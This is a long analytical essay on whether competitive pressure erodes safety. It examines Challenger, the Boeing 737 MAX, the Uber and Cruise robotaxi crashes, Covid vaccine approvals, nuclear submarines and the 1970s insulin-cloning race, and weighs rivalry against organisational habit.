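On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, did not work properly in cold weather. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

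The race to the Moon was over by then, but the shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites. NASA wanted to make 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990 but had managed only nine in 1985. William Rogers's presidential commission on the Challenger accident thought this schedule had strained the whole programme. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to please a major customer. It also described how NASA and Thiokol had for years accepted growing damage to the seals because earlier flights had survived it.

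*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains the launch mainly by that history. Engineers first found damage to an O-ring in 1981. They investigated, decided the remaining margin of safety was large enough, and officially accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. Nobody had to choose the schedule over the crew's lives, because each decision seemed reasonable and followed the approved procedure.

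Two pieces of evidence support Vaughan. The engineers began accepting damaged seals in 1981, when the shuttle flew only twice, so the crowded schedule of 1985 cannot explain how the practice started. NASA had also postponed Challenger's launch several times that January, once because of a faulty hatch and strong winds, so its managers would accept a delay for a problem they recognized as a reason to stop.

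The commission's account explains the final night better than Vaughan's does. Thiokol's engineers had stopped treating the risk as normal, and their managers told the vice-president for engineering to think like a manager. Vaughan also takes such pressure seriously, but argues that years of tight budgets and production targets had made it part of how people judged what was safe. The schedule probably mattered most when someone finally challenged the habit of accepting the risk.

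Challenger therefore shows that NASA could overlook a known danger without a race to the Moon. Vaughan's explanation resembles the Senate committee's in 1968, which blamed years of safe tests in pure oxygen for making people complacent about Apollo. Her explanation fits Soyuz 1 less well, because the Soviets had no run of successful Soyuz flights to reassure them, and the most recent spacecraft had come back with a hole in it.

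## Chasing a market rival: the Boeing 737 MAX and driverless cars

The Soviet Union skipped a test flight when it was behind in the Moon race, but it had taken similar risks when it was ahead. Companies trying to catch a rival offer another test of whether being behind leads to risk-taking. Boeing designed the 737 MAX to catch up with a more fuel-efficient plane from Airbus, its European competitor, and two MAX crashes killed 346 people. Uber and Cruise were competing with Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project in 2009. An Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged another along the road in 2023. These companies may have accepted more danger because they were behind, or they may have had careless habits that would have caused accidents anyway. The 2026 experiment with paid volunteers found only weak evidence that being behind makes people take risks.

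### How Airbus changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that Airbus said would use up to 15% less fuel. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, was not worried. He told employees in January 2011, "I don't think we will re-engine the 737", and expected Boeing to bring out a completely new small plane late in the decade.

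That spring, according to The New York Times, the head of American Airlines phoned the head of Boeing to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. On 20 July it announced an order for 260 Airbus planes, including 130 A320neos, and promised to buy 100 Boeing 737s with new engines. Boeing formally launched the 737 MAX in August.

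The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Its tone is harsh, but it quotes many internal documents that Boeing never expected outsiders to read.

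The first three of the five links are clear. Boeing had a rival, feared losing customers by waiting, and changed its plans within months. Putting new engines on the 737 was also cheaper than building a new plane, at about $3 billion compared with $10 billion by one industry analyst's estimate. But Albaugh knew in January that a new plane would cost more, so American's order explains the change of mind better than cost does.

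Airbus had also fitted new engines, so doing this was not in itself a lost safety step. It was harder for Boeing because the 737 dates from 1967 and sits close to the ground. The engines on the previous model cleared the runway by only 17 inches. Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher up, which changed how the plane handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

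### How MCAS became dangerous

At first, MCAS acted only when sensors detected both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force, the force that presses people into their seats in a tight turn. Flight tests then revealed handling problems at low speed, and in March 2016 managers approved a redesign. The new version could work at low speed without the g-force signal and could move the control surface on the tail about four times as far. It relied on a single sensor to measure the plane's angle to the air, and it could activate repeatedly.

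The House committee found that people at Boeing had noticed each of the main dangers. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016 another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he did not think so. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

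On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The same plane had survived the same fault the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches would cut power to the tail control. The captain of that flight did not record this in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

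Maintenance errors and mistakes by the crews contributed to the Lion Air crash, but the link between MCAS and the deaths is strong. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the Indonesian accident investigators pointed out that pilots who did not know about it might mistake it for an older system that moved the tail more slowly.

### What Boeing's documents give as reasons

The House committee attributes much of this to pressure to compete with Airbus. The documents it cites support that explanation much better for some decisions than for others.

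| Decision | Reason that appears in the record | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Put new engines on the 737 (2011) | Competition from Airbus | Albaugh's change of position, American's order and press reports |
| Avoid simulator training for pilots (from 2011) | Cost to airlines, payments to Southwest Airlines and a shortage of simulators | Contract terms and internal emails |
| Cut 2,000 hours from repeat testing of the electronics (2012) | Cost | Internal presentation |
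| Describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system (2013) | Cost, extra certification work and extra training | Meeting minutes and a database entry |
| Reject a computer-based check on airspeed (2013) | Cost and the risk of extra training | Internal emails and an engineer's complaint |
| Keep the 10-second test result from the FAA (from 2012) | Boeing had no duty to report it | Boeing's reply to the committee |
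| Delay repairing a faulty sensor warning until 2020 (2017) | Convenience, because a software update was due then | Boeing's written account |

Only the choice of engines is clearly connected to Airbus. The most important reason for the other choices was to avoid simulator training for pilots. In December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest that it would take at least $1 million off the price of each plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

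This promise affected what Boeing told the FAA. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, employees feared that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to existing software. Boeing later replied, correctly, that it had told regulators about MCAS many times and had sometimes called it new. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments. The panel thought the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a special review if they had fully understood MCAS.

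*Delegated certification* made the problem worse. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, and one of them approved the plan for describing MCAS. At least four of them knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

### Airbus, cost or habit?

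Competition could have caused the other decisions indirectly. Southwest may have got its promise because it could threaten to buy from Airbus, and the contract came only five months after American's order. But Boeing had designed the previous generation of 737s, in the 1990s, so that pilots could switch to it with little training. An airline that flies only 737s would want this whatever Airbus was doing.

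Lack of time is a weaker explanation. Managers tried to hurry people, and kept a countdown clock in the conference room where they reviewed the programme. But Boeing delivered the first MAX in May 2017, a few months earlier than planned, so it could have spent those months repeating the failure analysis without missing its date. Boeing wasn't short of money either, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

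The reliance on a single sensor is particularly informative because using a second would have cost almost nothing. Every MAX already had two, and after the crashes Boeing rewrote the software to compare them. As with the missing fire team in the Apollo 1 fire, leaving out such an easy precaution suggests that the people in charge did not recognise the danger. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken 10 seconds to respond. This account defends Teal against the charge that he knowingly accepted the risk, but it is also embarrassing for a chief engineer to admit.

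Boeing may instead have avoided comparing the sensors because a disagreement between them would have required a new warning, and therefore more training. The documents do not settle this. Either way, nobody put together facts known in different parts of the company, and the plan to make MCAS look minor made it less likely that a regulator would.

Boeing was ahead of Airbus with its earlier 787 Dreamliner, which entered service more than three years before the competing A350. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that the FAA's oversight was weak. The House committee found the same problems in the MAX. As a rough guess, this similarity is twice as likely if Boeing's habits were the main problem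 as it is if falling behind was. I kept the estimate that low, at 3 decibels, because the 787 was also late and over budget, which created pressures of its own.

Many current and former employees told the committee that those habits came from Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Employees who contact an investigation are likely to be unhappy with the company, but Stonecipher considered the change an achievement.

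Boeing also did not become more careful once it had caught up. By March 2017 it had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX. That year its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, talked a foreign airline out of simulator training and boasted of saving Boeing "a sick amount" of money. (In 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud over what he had told the FAA and airlines about MCAS.) Even after the Lion Air crash, Boeing proposed teaching pilots about MCAS only through printed material. Airbus still had more orders for its competing plane, so the rivalry was not over, but these decisions look more like a fixed policy on costs than an emergency measure.

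The best explanation therefore combines three causes. Rivalry explains why Boeing built the MAX instead of a new plane. Boeing's promise about training costs, which rivalry may have encouraged, best explains why the FAA and pilots knew so little about MCAS. A failure to understand the hazard best explains why MCAS relied on a single sensor. As with the Ford Pinto, competition seems to have affected safety more through cost than through haste.

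### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The system detected Herzberg about six seconds before the collision, KQED reported from the NTSB's early findings. But it repeatedly reclassified her, and each time it discarded its record of her movements. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop.

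Three protections were missing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. It had also prevented its own system from braking hard immediately and relied on the employee to react, but the system was "not designed to alert the operator", according to the NTSB's preliminary finding (quoted in Connecticut Public, 2018). In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Police said the employee was watching a television programme on a phone, but she told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's display.

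These safety steps are specific and well documented, and losing them clearly raised the risk. Volvo's simulations suggested that its emergency braking would probably have prevented the collision. A second employee might also have noticed Herzberg, or discouraged the first from watching television.

Uber's reasons are harder to establish. It told investigators that it had disabled hard braking to stop the cars from behaving erratically, such as by braking for harmless objects. It also said that the second employee had been there only to record data, not for safety. This explanation was in Uber's interest, but it is partly plausible because the second employee's duties did include labelling data on a laptop.

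There is good evidence that Uber was behind and that its leaders cared. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between interventions by its drivers in Arizona, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. In 2016, Anthony Levandowski, who had moved from Google to run Uber's driverless-car work, wrote to Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that he saw the work as a race and that second place was "first looser" (*sic*). The message became public through a lawsuit in which Waymo accused Uber of using stolen trade secrets.

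The message would be close to a smoking gun if Levandowski had removed the second employee, but Uber fired him in May 2017 and Kalanick resigned in June, months before the change. Their attitude may have persisted at Uber, but the message is much weaker evidence about a decision made under a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Other deadlines may also have mattered. The Times reported that the Arizona team was preparing to give Khosrowshahi a smooth demonstration ride in April 2018, and that Uber hoped to start a driverless taxi service by the end of the year.

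The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) named the distracted employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as an underlying problem. Uber's driverless-car unit had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Managers could watch recordings of employees in the cars but rarely did. Checking a sample of recordings would not have delayed the project much, so the failure to do it suggests poor habits more than haste. The report does not mention Waymo, but this is only weak evidence that competition with Waymo did not matter, because the NTSB was investigating the causes of a crash rather than the effects of competition.

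Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, with two employees in each car and the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It was even further behind Waymo by then, so being behind evidently did not prevent it from adopting these protections.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), is a different kind of case because the main safety step it lost came after the accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The driverless car mistook the collision for a side impact, according to Cruise, and pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

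Pulling out of traffic after a minor collision is normally a sensible precaution, but the Cruise car did so because it had not detected the person underneath it. This looks like a hazard nobody had understood, and there is no clear evidence that Cruise had cancelled a test that would have revealed it.

Cruise failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and regulators cannot stop a dangerous car if they do not know what it did. According to InsideEVs, Cruise's staff played a video in meetings the next day and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections often made it freeze or skip. The staff did not describe what the video was meant to show. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

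GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Rogerson's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (2024). The firm found no intentional deception but blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated procedures, mistaken judgements and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Welch's *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024) noted that Cruise had paid for the report.

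The criticism of Cruise's leaders is credible because it embarrassed Cruise, the client. The finding that nobody meant to deceive deserves less trust, because it helped the client while it faced criminal and civil investigations. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report, which went to the federal road safety regulator, had left out the dragging.

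The law firm attributes Cruise's behaviour mostly to habits. Luu, an engineer who summarised the report in detail, comments that behaviour the firm treats as unconscionable is normal at technology companies. If so, Cruise might have behaved the same way without a close competitor. But company insiders told The New York Times that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had put speed before safety because he wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft, a smaller taxi app. The insiders were anonymous and spoke while the company was in crisis, when it was easy to blame the chief executive.

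It is also unclear whether Cruise was behind. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo could do the same. Waymo's technology was probably more mature, and Vogt may have been worried about that, but a company that wants to dominate is not necessarily trying to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more risks because a rival is close.

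### How different was Waymo?

Waymo is a useful comparison because it competed with Uber around Phoenix and with Cruise in San Francisco, under the same state rules. On the same day in August 2023, California's regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. Differences in local regulation therefore cannot explain why only Cruise lost its permit.

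Waymo dropped a safety step too. In late 2017, around the time Uber went from two employees per car to one, Waymo began testing some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. But the number of people in each car is by itself a poor measure of how reckless the companies were, because an observer matters far more in a car that needs help every 13 miles than in one that seldom needs any.

A more important difference dates from about 2013, when Google let employees use a system that drove on motorways while they supervised it. Cameras showed them putting on make-up, using their phones and falling asleep. Google concluded that people could not reliably supervise a car that mostly drove itself, and abandoned the system to work on cars that would need no supervision. Uber later relied on this kind of supervision, although the industry already knew of the danger.

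This is evidence that the organisations differed, but Google's driverless-car project also had a very profitable parent company and no close competitor in 2013. It could afford to abandon a product. We do not know whether it would have done so if another company had been about to sell a similar one.

Waymo's later safety record is good, though much of the evidence comes from Waymo. Its researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The crashes appear in reports that companies must file with the government, but the result also depends on the estimates for human drivers.

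The record since then includes clear failures. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars had driven past stopped school buses. School officials in Austin, Texas, had asked it to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school, because its cars were still passing buses after a software update. Waymo declined. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation, and the federal road safety regulator opened another on 28 January.

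The decision in Austin is a specific case of a leader rejecting a precaution. Tesla had started a competing taxi service there in June 2025, so the first link was present, but no public evidence shows that Tesla influenced the decision. Waymo may have thought that its cars were still safer than the human drivers who would replace them.

### Would they have been safer without the rival?

The first three rows of the table cover the three counterfactual questions for each company that had a serious accident. The last row gives the most likely outcome without the rival.

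| Question | Boeing | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would have removed the rival? | Airbus delays the A320neo for several years | Waymo's driverless tests slip by two years | Waymo withdraws from San Francisco in early 2023 |
| Were there other reasons to hurry or save money? | The promise to Southwest and pressure for profits | The demonstration ride and the cost of test drivers | GM's forecast to investors of $50 billion a year from Cruise by 2030 |
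| What evidence bears on the answer? | Boeing planned a new plane in January 2011, but had similar problems with the 787 | Uber restored its protections while it was still behind | Cruise was already charging for driverless rides before Waymo in the city |
| What would probably have happened? | No MAX and no MCAS crashes, but perhaps other failures | A slower expansion, with equally poor supervision | A similar failure to tell regulators the full story |

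A delay to American's order alone would not have changed Boeing's decision, because Airbus had already collected about 1,000 orders and commitments for the A320neo by June 2011. If Airbus had not offered the plane at all, Boeing would probably have followed Albaugh's plan to build a completely new one. Rivalry was therefore probably necessary for these particular crashes. That does not mean it made Boeing less careful, since Boeing's new plane could have had a different fatal flaw.

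The answer for Uber is the least certain. Without Waymo, Uber might not have had a driverless-car programme, because it started one largely out of fear that another company would replace its drivers. If it had started one without a close rival, it might have kept two employees in each car for longer. It would still have lacked a safety manager unless someone had decided to appoint one.

Organisational habits explain these differences better than being behind does, but the two are hard to separate completely. Waymo was ahead, had more money and had learned about inattentive drivers before any rival was close. A company that kept its safety steps while clearly behind and short of money would be better evidence that habits matter more than position. Uber after its crash is the closest example, but by then it also had to worry about prosecutors, the NTSB and public opinion.

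Taking risks also didn't help Boeing, Uber or Cruise catch up. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, more than the estimated cost of designing a new plane. Uber announced a deal in December 2020 to give up its driverless-car unit, and GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service four years later. In Han and colleagues' model, developers would copy the safer company after seeing such results. But Cruise had five years to learn from Uber's crash, and it still needed to learn to tell regulators everything immediately, which it would not have learned by adding better brakes or a second employee.

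## Races in which safety held: vaccines, submarines and cloned insulin

Regulators oversaw both Boeing and Cruise, but they learned the most important facts late or in fragments. Outside restraint worked better in the race for Covid-19 vaccines, on the US Navy's nuclear submarines and, less completely, in the race to clone the gene for insulin. In each race, at least one competitor skipped a step that another kept, so we can compare the two.

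### Vaccines before an election

Vaccine developers saved months in 2020 by taking financial risks. They built factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments paid much of the cost. The safety step most at risk was the Phase 3 trial, the last stage of testing, in which tens of thousands of volunteers receive either the vaccine or a placebo.

On 8 September the heads of nine companies, including AstraZeneca, Moderna and Pfizer, promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a Phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective, as Dyer reported in *Covid-19*. This committed them to little that was new, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expected such a trial. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Vaccine Developers Pledge to Stand with Science* attributed the pledge to falling public confidence in vaccines developed quickly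 and amid political controversy. Companies can't sell many doses of a vaccine that people are afraid to take, so they had a commercial reason to make the promise together.

The pledge did not say how long companies should monitor volunteers after the last dose. The FDA wanted at least half of them to be followed for two months or more. Harmful reactions to vaccines usually begin within about six weeks, so this leaves time to notice and investigate them. The FDA also wanted safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2020).

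The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which had a Democratic majority, used internal emails and an interview with the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to reconstruct what happened next. The FDA sent its draft to the White House in September, when it was clear that two months of follow-up would push any authorisation past the presidential election on 3 November. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and other officials objected to the 60-day follow-up. President Trump called the guidance "a political move". On 6 October, after weeks of delay, the FDA published the two-month standard without permission, in an appendix to briefing papers. Meadows phoned Hahn later that day to say the White House had approved the formal guidance.

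Hahn's account makes him look good, but the order of events supports it. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) reported at the time that the formal guidance came out hours after the briefing papers.

The FDA had been less firm in August. It authorised convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients, the day before the Republican convention began, although scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had doubted the evidence. Hahn exaggerated the benefits at a press conference and then apologised. One of several differences between the two decisions was that the FDA had a specific number to defend for vaccines. Newspapers had reported the two-month standard in September, and Hahn told the subcommittee that any change would become public and reduce confidence further.

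The rule probably did delay Pfizer. The company had predicted results by late October, and TribLive noted that it was unclear whether that date allowed for one month of follow-up or two. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, but applied for authorisation only on 20 November, when it had the two months of data. More than 1,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 by then, so waiting did harm. But the first supplies were small, and authorisation a few weeks earlier would have protected few people straight away.

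This case has the first three of the five links but not the fourth. The companies had rivals and hurried, yet they kept the trial and the follow-up. The strongest pressure to shorten the follow-up came from an election, not a competing vaccine. The case therefore shows that a regulator can resist a political deadline, but it is weaker evidence that a regulator can resist pressure from competitors.

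### What Russia gained by going first

Russia's health ministry approved the Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials on 76 people and before its Phase 3 trial had begun. Rivalry is a good explanation for the early approval. Kirill Dmitriev, whose state investment fund paid for the vaccine, had compared the coming approval to the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, after which the vaccine was named. Moderna and Pfizer had already started their Phase 3 trials, so Russia was behind on testing when it claimed to be first.

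Approving the vaccine early gained Russia little time. Moscow began mass vaccination on 5 December, three days before Britain and nine days before the United States. Interim results published in February 2021 put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6%, although some outside scientists questioned the data. Approving it so early was riskier, but no disaster followed. Surveys that winter found that most Russians did not want the vaccine. The early approval may have contributed, but many Russians distrusted their government anyway.

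The institute that developed Sputnik V belonged to the health ministry that approved the vaccine, so the ministry was about as independent a reviewer as the Boeing employees who certified Boeing's designs. The FDA's independence also had limits. American law gives the power to authorise emergency vaccines to the health secretary, who had delegated it to the FDA and could have taken it back, but doing so a few weeks before an election would have drawn a lot of attention.

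### Two navies in the same race

The American and Soviet navies competed to build nuclear submarines throughout the Cold War. The United States led at first. Its *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, more than three years before the first Soviet nuclear submarine did.

On 4 July 1961 a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its coolant in the North Atlantic. The reactor had no backup cooling system, so crewmen entered its compartment and improvised one. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. The Soviet Union had hurried to match America's new missile submarines, so the accident looks like a result of taking risks to catch up.

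| By the end of 1991 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear submarines lost at sea | 2 | 3 |
| Deaths in those losses | 228 | About 100 |
| Reactor accidents on submarines that killed people | None reported | At least 3 (1961, 1968 and 1985) |
| Deaths in those accidents | 0 | About 27 |

More Americans than Soviets died in sunken nuclear submarines, even though the Soviet fleet was larger, so the American fleet was not safer in every respect. Its clear advantage was in reactor safety. The Soviets' being behind in the race can't fully explain this difference, because the 1985 accident happened during a submarine's refuelling in a shipyard, 27 years after the first Soviet nuclear submarine went to sea. By then, organisational habits are a better explanation.

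Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American naval reactor programme from 1949 to 1982. He also held a post at the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and had strong supporters in Congress, so an admiral who wanted a submarine sooner could not simply order him to accept a doubtful reactor. His office controlled reactor design, chose and trained the officers who ran the reactors, and could stop a crew from operating one. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, Congress asked one of Rickover's successors to explain the programme's record. *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (2003) credited a "culture of safety". That is an insider's praise, but the lack of reactor accidents supports it.

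Rickover's rules did not cover the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963, USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board (U.S. Navy figures). Investigators thought that a seawater pipe had probably burst and that the flooding had led the reactor to shut down. During a recent overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14% of them below standard. It left most of the others untested, apparently because stripping the insulation would have delayed the ship.

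*Thresher* offers a useful comparison because its reactor and its pipes were in the same vessel, with the same rival and much the same schedule. An office with the authority to refuse oversaw the reactor, but nobody had comparable authority over the pipes. The comparison is imperfect because strict reactor procedures may have made it harder for the crew to restore power in time. Rickover's office later changed those procedures to allow a faster restart.

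The navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, only six months after the Cuban missile crisis. It then set up SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it surface in an emergency. Inspectors require records of each part's material, manufacture and testing, sometimes back to the mine the metal came from, according to NAVSEA, the navy command in charge.

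The navy often notes that it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified one at sea. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because 13 of the 16 sank before the end of the Second World War. From 1946 to 1963 the navy lost about one every six years. At that rate, it would have lost four or five more by the end of 1991. It lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE-certified. Other things also improved, but the record is still good evidence that the programme made submarines safer.

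NAVSEA notes that *Scorpion* was not certified and that nobody knows why it sank. The navy had postponed much of the submarine's SUBSAFE work and shortened its overhaul to return it to service sooner. So the first four links are present even in a fleet known for its caution, but we can't establish the fifth without knowing why the submarine sank.

### The race for the insulin gene

In the 1970s people with diabetes depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. Several teams hoped to put the insulin gene into bacteria, which could then make human insulin in large quantities. To carry a gene into a bacterium, they spliced it into a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA. Many scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. In 1974 they agreed to pause some experiments, and in 1976 the NIH issued safety rules for the research it funded, under which scientists could use only plasmids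 that the NIH's director had certified.

A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) broke that rule. The dates below come from *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, which Cook-Deegan wrote for a federal bioethics commission. The paper also reprints part of a 1995 court ruling on the affair.

| 1977 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | An NIH committee provisionally approves a new plasmid, pBR322. Axel Ullrich at UCSF hears the news by phone and starts using it |
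| 4 February | Ullrich and colleagues learn that the director has not certified it |
| 2 March | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene |
| 9–15 March | Howard Goodman, who runs the laboratory, discusses the work with two companies, Eli Lilly and Genentech |
| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria |
| 18 April | The NIH certifies a different plasmid, pMB9, and Ullrich repeats the work with it |
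| 23 May | UCSF announces that it has cloned the gene |
| 7 July | The NIH certifies pBR322 |
| 30 September | The journal *Science* reveals the violation |

The violation probably began as a mistake. Ullrich heard about the committee's decision third-hand, and a colleague working on a different gene made the same error. But misunderstanding fails a hoop test as an explanation for what happened after 4 February. In 1995 the judge found that the team had knowingly broken the rules after that date and had kept using the results for commercial reasons. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March include the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

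That note is close to a smoking gun for concealment, but it explains less about why the team carried on in February. The recorded talks with companies began more than a month after the team learned that pBR322 was uncertified. Scientific rivalry is a more likely reason, since Cook-Deegan describes teams working around the clock to be first.

Walter Gilbert, whose Harvard group was the main rival, later testified for Lilly that UCSF's published data had come from pBR322. As a former competitor, he was not an ideal witness, but Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be chance. On appeal, Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, accepted that the UCSF team appeared to have used pBR322, but reversed the ruling that this made the resulting patent unenforceable.

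The fifth link clearly fails. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest options available. The rules had therefore made Ullrich repeat the work with a less safe plasmid, pMB9.

Harvard's group had to follow a local ban as well as the rules. The city of Cambridge stopped such research for several months. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a member of the group, therefore moved to a laboratory in New York State, where a year of experiments failed, according to ASCB's *Lydia Villa-Komaroff Learned in the Lab*. The group then borrowed a secure laboratory at MIT for a year while Harvard built its own, as Gil (1978) reported in *A Scientific Race*.

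Work on the human gene required even stricter containment. In 1978 Gilbert took a team to Porton Down, a British military research centre, for a month, but stray rat DNA contaminated the samples. In *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, Gilbert recalls changing all his clothes, showering on the way in and out, and having a gas mask ready. These precautions count against the claim in Chira (1978), *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, that the team went because British rules were less strict. Gilbert told Gil "I like to rush", so the rules explain the group's restraint better than his temperament does.

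It is hard to say how much the NIH's rules delayed Harvard, because failed experiments and dirty glassware also slowed it down. Genentech and its partners won the race to make human insulin in 1978. They built the gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, and the rules required much less containment for the chemical method. The rules therefore affected which method won but did not stop the race.

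Waiting for the NIH to certify pMB9 would have delayed UCSF by about three months. Harvard's bacteria did not make rat insulin until July 1978, so UCSF would probably still have cloned the gene first. But nobody at UCSF could have known that in February 1977. The appeal judges dismissed as "unfounded speculation" the argument that UCSF might have lost its place by obeying the rules.

### What made restraint work

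| Restraint | Vaccines | Submarines | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator able to refuse | The FDA could keep a vaccine off the market | Rickover's office could for reactors, but nobody could for *Thresher*'s pipes | The NIH could withhold grants but relied on laboratories to report problems |
| Customer | The public had to be willing to take the vaccine | The navy wanted ships quickly as well as safely | Lilly asked which plasmid UCSF had used, and Goodman would not say |
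| Liability | A 2020 declaration shielded companies from most lawsuits | Sailors generally can't sue the government for injuries in service | No sign that it mattered |
| Strong manager | Hahn held firm on vaccines but not on plasma | Rickover | UCSF's department head let Ullrich proceed without checking |
| Publicity | It made weakening the standard costly | Soviet secrecy hid K-19's accident for decades | A reporter exposed the violation |

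Liability did the least to keep these races safe. Vaccine companies kept their trials even though the law protected them from most claims, so fear of lawsuits can't be the main reason they kept them.

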